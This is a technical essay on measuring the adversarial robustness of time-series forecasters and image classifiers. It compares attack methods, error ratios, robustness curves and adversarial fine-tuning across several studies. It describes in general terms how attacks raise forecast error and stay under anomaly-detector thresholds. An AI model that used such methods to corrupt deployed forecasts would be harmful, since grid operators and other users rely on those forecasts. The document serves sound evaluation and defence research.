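A deployed forecasting model makes a new forecast every hour or day, and its consecutive inputs overlap. If each input contains 96 readings, a reading can appear in up to 96 inputs. Most attacks perturb each input separately, so they may raise Monday's noon reading in one input and lower it in the next, although the meter recorded only one value. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires a single change per reading, limited to 10% of its value.

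This requirement affects some models more than others. Take a linear forecaster with weights of 3, −2 and 1 on the last three readings, and another with a weight of 2 on each. If the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.5 and treats every input separately, he can raise either model's forecasts by 3. If he must change a reading the same way in every input that includes it, he can still raise every forecast of the second model by 3 by raising all the readings. But the first model uses each reading in three forecasts, with weights of 3, −2 and 1, so a change that raises two of them lowers the third, and he can raise its forecasts by only 1 on average.

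Su and colleagues designed an attack for settings where several inputs contain the same reading. At each step, the attack sums each reading's gradients over all the inputs that contain it and moves the reading in the direction of the total, with some momentum from earlier steps. They also adapted older attacks by computing changes for each input separately, then picking one of the changes to each reading at random.

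Results with and without the requirement are not comparable. On road traffic data, PGD raised the MSE of the TimesNet network by 59.6% when it could treat inputs separately and by 2.8% when it could not. Part of that drop comes from the random picking, because the new attack raised the MSE by 15.5% under the same requirement.

The choice of attack also changes the ranking of the models. On electricity data, Su and colleagues compared their attack with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. Both had the same 10% limit and the same requirement of one change per reading:

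| Model | Clean MSE | MSE under BIM | Rise | MSE under the new attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 0.195 | 0.212 | 8.8% | 0.225 | 15.5% |
| SegRNN | 0.206 | 0.223 | 8.2% | 0.237 | 14.8% |
| TimesNet | 0.259 | 0.277 | 6.9% | 0.322 | 24.2% |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.163 | 5.8% | 0.240 | 55.6% |

Of the four models, iTransformer has the smallest percentage increase in error under BIM and the largest under the new attack. Its attacked error also goes from the lowest of the four to the second highest. Since an attacker could use either method, the larger errors are better estimates of the error an attacker can cause.

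The new attack meets the consistency requirement, but a hacker couldn't yet run it on live data. To choose the change for one reading, it uses inputs that end as many as 95 readings later, along with the true values that follow them. It therefore works only for someone who already has the whole series on file, such as a researcher.

A limit of 10% of each reading prevents an attack from changing readings of zero, such as solar output at night. Like a scaling target, the limit also depends on where the unit has its zero.

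The two studies also report opposite effects of input length. Su and colleagues found lower errors under attack as SegRNN's input grew from 48 to 120 readings, whereas Zhang and colleagues found much higher errors as inputs grew from 128 to 512. They tested different models under different budgets, so neither result settles how input length affects robustness. Models with different input lengths also face different attacks at the same $r$, because a fixed share of a longer input contains more values. Half of 128 values is 64, while half of 512 is 256.

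### Attacks at chosen moments

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues limit when the attack occurs. Their attacker keeps a rolling record of the widths of the model's prediction intervals and attacks only when the current interval is among the widest tenth. The factor of 2.42 mentioned earlier is relative to another attack that ignores the intervals.

The study gives no clean error, but the results at different budgets allow an estimate. On electricity data from 25 homes in Texas, the RMSE rises almost in a straight line with the budget, and extending the line back to a budget of zero gives the first column below:

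| Attack | Budget 0 (estimated) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, chosen moments | 0.22 | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| One step, rival | 0.07 | 0.098 | 0.130 | 0.161 |
| BIM, chosen moments | 0.22 | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| BIM, rival | 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.177 |

An attack with no budget changes nothing, so both algorithms should start from the same clean error, and they nearly do. A third algorithm starts from the same values, though the lines agree less well on the study's other data set. The chosen moments therefore probably had more than three times the error of the others before any attack. At the smallest budget, the attack added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the RMSE at the chosen moments, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for the rival algorithm. The increase in MSE at the chosen moments was about as large as the rival's or larger, because the same increase in error adds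 more squared error where the error is already large.

This kind of attack is realistic, since an attacker may want to act rarely, but it makes models hard to compare. The timing of the attack depends on each model's intervals, so two models are attacked at different moments. A model whose intervals correctly widen before difficult hours would have more of its worst hours counted in its score. Evaluators could remove this difference by attacking both models at the same moments, chosen by something outside the models, such as peaks in demand, and reporting both models' clean errors at those moments.

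### Weak attacks and robust models

A low attacked error can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Zhang and colleagues' results for TimeMoE suggest a poor search. On all eight data sets, PGD did less damage to TimeMoE than SimBA did. Among the four models, TimeMoE's RED on Jena weather was the lowest under PGD (0.04) and the second highest under SimBA (0.41).

An attacker with full access can run both attacks, and so can do at least as much damage as the more damaging one. Under PGD alone, TimeMoE has the lowest RED of the four models on five data sets. If each model is scored by the more damaging attack, TimeMoE has the lowest RED only on the sales data, and UniTS has the lowest on six data sets, though on Jena weather its RED is 0.40 against 0.41 for the next model.

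Gradient-based attacks fail in this way when a model's gradients give little information about which changes would do damage, which researchers call gradient masking. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which gradient masking also made a robustness score misleading, though that score was computed from a model's gradients without running an attack.

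PGD also performs badly in another forecasting study, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), which tests attacks that have to stay below a detector's threshold. On US births, the model's MAE was 379.1 on clean data, 379.5 under PGD and 922.4 under a second attack labelled DDA, so testing with PGD alone would make the model look almost immune. On river flow, PGD lowered the MAE from 10.62 on clean data to 8.89, while DDA raised it to 12.43.

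The main results include no PGD figures for Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which convert their input into categories. TimesFM's RED on Jena weather is 38.32 under PGD but 2.19 under SimBA, so if TimesFM had also used categories, the study would have reported only the SimBA figure. Nobody knows whether a better attack on Chronos would reveal a similar weakness. Comparing Chronos under SimBA with TimesFM under PGD is unfair to TimesFM, and comparing all six models under SimBA only shows how they fare against that one algorithm.

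An attacker can also build the perturbation on one model and use it against another, but such transferred attacks tend to be weaker. In Su and colleagues' tests on electricity data, their attack raised the MSE by 25.7% on average when they built it on the target model and by 8.0% when they built it on a different one.

An attack's strength depends on how much computation it is allowed as well as on its algorithm. Zhang and colleagues found that zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates gradients by making tiny changes to each input value and watching the output, was the weakest of their attacks, but they limited it to 500 queries. If that limit counts single runs of the model, it allows fewer than four full gradient estimates, because each estimate needs at least one query for each of the 128 input values. At a step size of 0.05, ZOO could then move each value by no more than about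 0.2, although the test allowed 0.5.

#### Taking the worst result

The usual remedy is to run several attacks and keep the largest error for each forecast at each budget. The order of steps matters:

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Error under SimBA | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Larger of the two | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

The larger of the published means is 6, but an attacker who can choose the attack separately for each forecast achieves 8.5. The worst published average, used above for TimeMoE, is therefore only a lower bound on the damage.

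Researchers should run the same attacks on every model, with the same number of steps, queries and restarts. Adding attacks can only raise the largest error found, so a model attacked in five ways will tend to look worse than one attacked in two. When a model draws random samples to make its forecasts, the largest of many noisy errors is partly luck, so researchers should run the input that produced it through the model again with fresh samples and report the new error.

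### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots the attacked error over a range of budgets rather than at a single one, starting from the clean error at a budget of zero. Zhang and colleagues plot such curves to complement RED. In these curves, Moirai stays stable on births as the budget grows but degrades badly on cloud monitoring.

Curves can cross. Suppose that model V's error is 2 on clean data and rises by 3 for each unit of budget, while W's is 6 and rises by 1:

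| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Model W | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

V is more accurate below a budget of 2 and W above it. V has the lower average error over budgets of 1 and 2 (6.5 against 7.5), but W has the lower average over budgets from 1 to 4 (8.5 against 9.5). Averaging over budgets always means assuming how often each one will occur. Zhang and colleagues report an average over 16 combinations, which treats an attacker who can change every reading by a full standard deviation as just as likely as one who can change only a quarter of the readings by a quarter of a standard deviation.

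As with targeted attacks, a perfect search never does worse with a larger budget, so the curve should never fall. A researcher can enforce this by carrying forward the worst input found at smaller budgets. Otherwise two curves may cross only because one search failed at one point.

#### Summaries with a limit

McCoppin and colleagues argue that differences in performance don't matter once a model has become too poor to use. They give the example of a machine that sorts mail by reading handwriting, where errors above 5% might cost more than the machine saves. Their measure, expected viable performance (EVP), is the area under a classifier's accuracy curve up to the point where the accuracy falls below a limit $\tau$:

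$$\text{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} a(\delta)\, d\delta$$

Here $a(\delta)$ is the accuracy when perturbations have size $\delta$, and $D_\tau$ is the smallest size at which the accuracy is below $\tau$. In practice, researchers test a series of sizes and add up the areas of the strips between them.

McCoppin and colleagues compare EVP with two earlier summaries. ROBY also uses an accuracy limit, but measures only the range of perturbation sizes the classifier tolerates, as a share of all plausible sizes. The accuracy-robustness area (ARA) has no such limit and measures the area between the accuracy curve and the level of random guessing. The choice of summary affected the ranking of several image classifiers they tested. Training against large perturbations improved accuracy mostly where it was already below their limit of 70%, and reduced it where it was above, so it raised ARA but lowered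 EVP.

Error rises where accuracy falls, so to use EVP for forecasts, a researcher has to convert error into a measure of performance, such as how far the error lies below the limit. If the limit is 10, V stays within it up to a budget of 2.7 and W up to a budget of 4. W is better by the range of budgets it tolerates, but V is better by the area between the error curve and the limit, at 10.7 against 8, because its errors at small budgets are much lower.

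The researcher could also measure the area down from the error of a naive forecast, stopping at the same limit as before. If the naive error is 20, the areas become 37.3 for V and 48 for W, so W is better by area too. A higher starting point gives more weight to the range of budgets and less to accuracy within that range. Either starting point is valid, but a published area is hard to interpret unless the starting point is also reported.

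McCoppin and colleagues suggest default accuracy limits for classifiers based on the number of classes, such as 75% for two classes and 25% for ten. Forecasts have no comparable chance level, so the limit has to depend on how the forecast is used, or on a naive forecast that the user could fall back on. Testing only four perturbation sizes, as Zhang and colleagues do, is too few to show exactly where a curve crosses a limit.

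### Averaging ratios

The ratio of attacked to clean error has to be averaged with care. Suppose that an attack on two data sets gives these ratios:

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Model Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. X looks more affected than Y under the arithmetic mean but less affected under the geometric mean.

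Inverting the ratios can change how the arithmetic mean ranks the models. Clean error divided by attacked error is 0.1 and 1 for X, with a mean of 0.55, and 0.25 for Y on both data sets. A higher value now means less damage, so X looks less affected than Y, whereas the arithmetic mean of the original ratios made X look more affected. The geometric mean ranks the models the same way whether or not the ratios are inverted.

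The geometric mean is a good measure of the factor by which an attack typically multiplies a model's error. But it hides the risk of a rare disaster, and a user who depends on data set 1 has good reason to prefer Y. For estimating expected loss, the arithmetic mean of attacked errors on a common scale is better than any mean of ratios.

The geometric mean should be taken over the ratios, not the REDs, which are the ratios minus one. X has REDs of 9 and 0, whose geometric mean is 0, the same as if the attack had never worked. Some REDs are also negative, and the geometric mean is not generally defined for negative numbers.

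Zhang and colleagues don't say which kind of mean they take over budgets. Their SimBA results show that the choice of average over data sets can matter. The arithmetic mean of the eight REDs is 0.43 for Chronos and 0.40 for Moirai, so Chronos looks slightly more affected. The medians, 0.35 and 0.40, give the opposite order, and Moirai has the higher RED on five of the eight data sets. The difference comes from the births data set, without which the mean for Chronos falls to 0.33 and Moirai's stays at 0.40. The births data set contains a single series with 36 forecast windows, while the electricity data set has 370 series.

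#### Clean errors close to zero

When a clean forecast is nearly perfect, the ratio of attacked error to clean error can be in the thousands. The geometric mean reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect of such a ratio, and a single attacked error of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Leaving out forecasts with tiny clean errors also biases the comparison, because it removes more forecasts from the more accurate model.

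A few extreme ratios have little effect on the median. Another option is to set a floor for the denominator that is the same for every model and large enough to matter. The sensor's measurement error is one possible floor, since a ratio has no practical meaning if its denominator is an error too small for the sensor to detect. With a floor of 0.5, a forecast whose error rises from 0.001 to 1 gets a ratio of 2 instead of 1,000. The choice of floor can affect the ranking, so it helps to report results for more than one floor.

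#### Ratio of means and mean of ratios

A researcher can avoid most tiny denominators by adding up the errors first and dividing the totals. This ratio of means is also an average of the individual ratios $R_i$, but with each one weighted by its clean error $c_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i R_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Two models with different clean errors therefore use different weights, which can produce a strange result:

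| | Data set 1: clean, attacked | Ratio | Data set 2: clean, attacked | Ratio | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1, 5 | 5 | 10, 20 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Model N | 10, 40 | 4 | 1, 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

M has the higher ratio on both data sets but the lower ratio of means, because M's clean errors come mostly from data set 2, where the attack had little effect on either model, while N's come mostly from data set 1. The mean of ratios is higher for M (3.5) than for N (2.75), as is the ratio on each data set. The average of individual PRS values differs from the PRS of the average errors for a similar reason.

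### Paired confidence intervals

Small differences between the models' averages may be due to the choice of series. A confidence interval helps the researcher judge this, but only if it is based on the difference between the two models on each series. Some series are easy to attack whichever model forecasts them, and taking the difference before averaging cancels this variation.

Pairing scores by data set can make it easier to tell whether two models differ. Under SimBA, the mean RED over the eight data sets is 2.24 for TimesFM and 1.35 for TabPFN-TS. If the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.9, so the models might be equally affected. If the scores are paired, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and TimesFM clearly has the higher RED. For Chronos and Moirai, the paired interval runs from about −0.2 to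 0.3, so the data don't show which is more affected.

These intervals assume that the eight data sets are like a random sample of the data sets one cares about, which is doubtful. They also don't correct for RED's dependence on clean error or account for untried, stronger attacks.

Overlapping inputs within one data set share most of their readings, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate series. Resampling whole series, or long blocks of time if there is only one series, therefore gives a more reliable confidence interval than resampling individual forecasts.

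The clean and attacked errors also have to come from the same forecasts. In Su and colleagues' road traffic results, SegRNN has a clean MSE of 0.694, but its MSE is lower under every attack built on another model. One attack that changed the other three models' errors by at most 0.4% lowered SegRNN's by 3.8%, to 0.668. Small changes to the input may help this model, or the clean figure may come from a different run. If the true clean error is 0.668, the strongest attack raised SegRNN's MSE by 8%, twice the published 4%.

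## Judging a defence that also changes the clean error

To test a defence, researchers compare versions of a model with and without it. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs. It changes the model's weights, and so usually its clean error. A measure that depends on clean error can then make a useful defence look harmful, or the reverse.

### Four possible outcomes

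Suppose that a forecaster has a clean error of 4 and an attacked error of 10, and that four defences change these errors in different directions:

| | Clean error | Attacked error | Added error | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Both errors fall | 2 | 9 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Both errors rise | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Clean rises, attacked falls | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Clean falls, attacked rises | 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

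If a defence raises clean error and lowers attacked error, the difference and the ratio between them both shrink, so added error and RED also fall. The defended model is then more robust by all three measures. If the defence lowers clean error and raises attacked error, the model is less robust by all three.

Attacked error can disagree with added error or RED only if clean and attacked error move in the same direction. One version is then more accurate both with and without an attack, and is the better choice. For example, clean and attacked errors of 2 and 9 are better than 4 and 10 despite the higher added error and RED, while 7 and 11 are worse than 4 and 10 despite the lower RED. When a defence trades clean accuracy for accuracy under attack, added error and RED agree with attacked error, but they don't show whether the trade is worth making.

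When both errors fall, added error rises if the clean error fell by a larger absolute amount than the attacked error, and RED rises if it fell by a larger percentage. This can easily happen to RED when the model was already accurate, because a small drop is a large percentage of a small clean error. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier that helps align crystals used to deflect stray particles in an accelerator. Fine-tuning on PGD attacks raised its accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the budget, and its clean accuracy by 0.4%. RED can rise after this kind of improvement. For example, if clean accuracy goes from 99% to 99.4% and attacked accuracy from 60% to 70%, the clean error rate falls by 40% and the attacked error rate by 25%, so RED rises from 39 to 49.

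### A state-space forecaster before and after fine-tuning

Anand and Pappas report such a case for a forecaster in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. Their model, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the past from one time step to the next. It forecasts 12 steps from the previous 84. They trained it on clean data, attacked it, and then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs with the true future values as targets. The attacked inputs made up about 1% of the data.

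The attacker here must avoid a detector, which is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input to a few numbers (two to six in these tests) and tries to rebuild the input from them. The detector raises an alarm if the rebuilt input differs too much from the input it received. The attacker follows the gradient that increases the forecast error and stops before a step that would set off the alarm.

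An attack limited only by the detector's alarm could be larger against one version of the model than against the other, so Anand and Pappas gave the perturbations the same overall size for both. This makes the comparison fairer, although a real attacker would make the perturbation as large as the detector allowed against whichever version was in use.

They measured these MAEs on 50 test samples per data set. The added errors and REDs follow from them:

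| Data set and version | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Added MAE | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow, original | 10.62 | 12.06 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| River flow, fine-tuned | 7.35 | 10.10 | 2.75 | 0.37 |
| San Francisco traffic, original | 0.01206 | 0.06922 | 0.05716 | 4.74 |
| San Francisco traffic, fine-tuned | 0.01274 | 0.06549 | 0.05275 | 4.14 |
| US births, original | 379.1 | 380.3 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
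| US births, fine-tuned | 366.1 | 367.2 | 1.1 | 0.003 |

On river flow, the fine-tuned model has a lower error under attack (10.10) than the original has on clean data (10.62). It still looks less robust by both measures, because fine-tuning nearly doubled the added error and almost tripled RED. Both rose because the clean error fell by 31% and the attacked error by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues warn that RED may overstate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low. The clean error here isn't very low, so a defence can cause the same problem by improving the clean forecasts.

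The larger added error doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model's forecasts moved further, either. By the triangle inequality, the average displacement was between 1.44 and 22.68 for the original model and between 2.75 and 17.45 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning could have made the forecasts harder to move while making each movement more harmful, because when a forecast starts close to the truth, a shift that happens to go towards the truth can remove less error.

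Anand and Pappas also derive a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on the true values being forecast. In a simplified version of Spacetime, the forecast is a matrix $H$ times the input, so a perturbation with Euclidean norm 1 can shift the forecast by at most the largest singular value of $H$. Comparing this value before and after fine-tuning would show whether the defence made the simplified model less sensitive. Their formula for $H$ also shows that if certain matrices in the model are unstable, their bound on the shift grows exponentially with the length of the input or of the forecast. When they trained small linear models on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack increased with both lengths.

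#### What the gains show

On traffic, fine-tuning made the clean forecasts slightly worse and the attacked ones better, and all three measures of robustness improved. On births, the clean and attacked errors both fell by about 13, so the added error barely changed.

The births result is weak evidence of robustness because the gradient attack raised either version's error by only about 1. DDA, the study's other attack, more than doubled the original model's error, although it had to avoid a different detector. DDA rescales the whole input and relies on the forecast changing roughly in proportion. It needs no access to the model, but the attacker has to know the true future values. Anand and Pappas report DDA results only for the original models, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning would protect against DDA.

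They attribute the lower clean errors on births and river flow to reduced overfitting, meaning that the original model had partly memorised its training data. The crystal alignment study gives a similar explanation, that attacked inputs act as extra training data where real data are scarce. If so, random noise might have helped the clean forecasts just as much. Fine-tuning a third version on inputs with random noise of the same size would show how much of the gain came from training on attacks. The small number of test samples is another reason for caution, particularly on traffic, where the clean error rose by less than 6%.

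### Relative robustness

Taori and colleagues define the relative robustness of a protected classifier $f'$, derived from an unprotected classifier $f$, as

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

where $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the altered images. For a forecaster, this becomes the original's attacked error minus the defended version's attacked error, so a positive value still means that the defence helped.

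Relative robustness suits this comparison because both versions do the same task on the same data. Its formula doesn't divide by or subtract a clean error, so neither version's clean error can distort it. A user can also read it as how much the defence would reduce error during an attack.

Relative robustness can be negative for a model that looks robust by other measures. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained image classifiers on video, scoring each by its worst prediction among neighbouring frames. On one collection of videos, the classifiers' effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the trend predicts from clean accuracy) averaged 6.7 points. But the relative robustness of those built on the ResNet-50 design averaged −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate on the same test, on average, than their unprotected counterparts. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful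 defence should score above zero on both measures.

Relative robustness doesn't show why the attacked error changed. Since attacked error is clean error plus added error, the improvement splits into two parts:

| Data set | Relative robustness | From lower clean error | From lower added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 1.96 | 3.27 | −1.31 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.00373 | −0.00068 | 0.00441 |
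| US births | 13.1 | 13.0 | 0.1 |

A negative number in the last two columns means the corresponding part of the error rose. Nearly all of the improvement on births would remain without an attack, while all of the improvement on traffic depends on one. A user choosing between the versions doesn't need this split, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the defence protects against attacks.

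The attacker also has to attack the defended version afresh, because reusing the weaker transferred perturbations would make almost any defence look effective.

Zhang and colleagues report in their revised study that simple adversarial fine-tuning makes foundation models substantially more robust, even when the training data come from other domains. This matters because the models would be much less convenient if defending them required data from each new series. But a lower RED alone wouldn't show that fine-tuning helps. If it raised a model's clean error from 0.02 to 0.04 and its attacked error from 0.08 to 0.09, RED would fall from 3 to 1.25, even though the relative robustness would be −0.01 and the forecasts would be worse both with and without an attack.

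### Dividing by the size of the attack

Relative robustness requires attacks of equal strength. In another experiment, on electricity use, Anand and Pappas compared three fine-tuned versions of Spacetime whose attackers had different limits. One attacker had to avoid the autoencoder detector, another had to avoid a detector that compares each reading with earlier forecasts of it, and the last had an ordinary limit on the size of the changes. The resulting attacks differed greatly in size, so Anand and Pappas divided the attacked MAE by the size of the attack. The last column uses the added MAE instead:

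| Attacker's limit | Clean MAE | Attack size | Attacked MAE | Attacked MAE ÷ size | Added MAE ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast comparison | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Size of changes | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The paper concludes that training against the autoencoder gives the most robust model, about 10% better than training with an ordinary size limit. Subtracting the clean error before dividing by attack size reverses the order. The clean error makes up about 46 of each attacked MAE, so it adds 0.20 to the ratio for the smallest attack but only 0.07 for the largest.

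The reversed order is not reliable either, because the differences are small and damage may not grow in proportion to the size of an attack. Running attacks of the same size against all three versions, as in the tests on river flow, traffic and births, would avoid the division. Testing the original model the same way would also show how much each kind of training helped. Its clean MAE was 48.18, so all three versions improved on clean data.

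### The clean accuracy that robust classifiers give up

Often nobody has published results for an undefended version of the same model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that papers on robust image classifiers usually report the defended model's clean and attacked accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary classifier would be. A defended model with 84% clean accuracy could therefore have lost two points to the defence, or ten.

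Bunzel took 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard combination of four attacks. He compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers on three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has small images in a hundred, and ImageNet has larger images in a thousand. All figures except the number of models are percentages or percentage points:

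| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each pixel | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, limit on each pixel | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

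The largest group contains 98 robust models, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. These models misclassify 12.5% of clean images on average, while the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5%. The average gap is 12.01 points, which means the robust models make about 25 times as many mistakes on clean images.

Adversarial training doesn't account for the whole gap, because the best ordinary classifier may also have a better design. Comparing models with similar architectures comes closer to isolating the effect of the defence and reduces the gap to 7.59 points. This still isn't a true before-and-after comparison, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture for about half of the 186 models and had to use a related one. The training methods may differ as well.

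The ten most robust models in this group are 5.85 points behind the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy, less than half the average gap. These models may have better designs or more training data, which would improve both clean and attacked accuracy, so the smaller gap doesn't show that greater robustness means losing less clean accuracy. Measuring how much the defence itself lowered clean accuracy requires comparing each model with its own undefended version.

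Bunzel keeps clean and attacked accuracy separate because any single score would hide part of the trade-off. This is sensible for a public benchmark because its readers face different risks. A user who can estimate how often attacks will happen can combine the two accuracies into one score.

### How often attacks have to happen

Let $c$ and $a$ be the original model's clean and attacked errors, and let $c'$ and $a'$ be those of the defended version. If the defence raises the clean error and lowers the attacked error, both versions have the same average error when the share of attacked forecasts is

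$$p^* = \frac{c' - c}{(c' - c) + (a - a')}$$

The break-even share is the rise in clean error divided by the fall in added error. If the attacker reaches a larger share than this, the defended version has the lower average error.

On San Francisco traffic, the clean error rose by 0.00068 and the attacked error fell by 0.00373, so the break-even share is 0.00068 / 0.00441, or about 15%. That is a lot of attacks for most users, so the original model is probably the better choice unless attacked forecasts do unusual harm. The estimate is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the true reduction in attacked error were half as large, the break-even share would be 27%. On river flow and births, the fine-tuned version is better at any attack frequency because both of its errors are lower.

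Heinrich and colleagues trained wind power models on attacked data. The break-even share is about 2.5% for their national model and 52% for their single-farm model, which was not very vulnerable even before this training.

Bunzel's averages allow a rough calculation for image classifiers, with error rates in place of forecast errors. The assumption most favourable to the defence is that the attack fools an ordinary classifier on every image. In that case, the average robust model in the largest group, which is 7.59 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model with a similar architecture, breaks even when about 12% of images are attacked. The most robust model in that group is 75.28% accurate under attack and 5.90 points behind the best ordinary classifier on clean images, so it breaks even at about 7%.

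These calculations give every unit of error the same weight. If an error does $k$ times as much harm during an attack, the saving $a - a'$ counts $k$ times:

$$p^* = \frac{c' - c}{(c' - c) + k\,(a - a')}$$

With $k = 10$, the break-even share on the traffic data falls from 15% to about 2%. A user with only a rough idea of the attack frequency and the harm can still check whether the decision stays the same across the plausible range.

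Training only on attacked inputs optimises for the case $p = 1$, in which every forecast is under attack. Anand and Pappas set up the problem this way too, with a forecaster that minimises its squared error against the worst attack that avoids the detector. Someone who expects attacks on one forecast in a hundred might do better to include clean inputs in the fine-tuning, so the model doesn't lose accuracy on the other 99.

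Some defences also have a drawback that the clean error doesn't measure. *RobustFTS*, a defence for financial forecasters, combines adversarial training with added noise and a detector that flags suspicious inputs. It raises the rate of robust predictions from 12.4% to 73.2% and increases the clean RMSE by only 2%. The break-even formula can't combine these figures, because one is a success rate and the other is an error. The detector catches 89.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. If 1% of inputs are attacked, then out of 10,000 inputs it flags about 89 of the 100 attacked ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. About 85% of the alarms are false, and someone has to check the flagged inputs or do without their forecasts.
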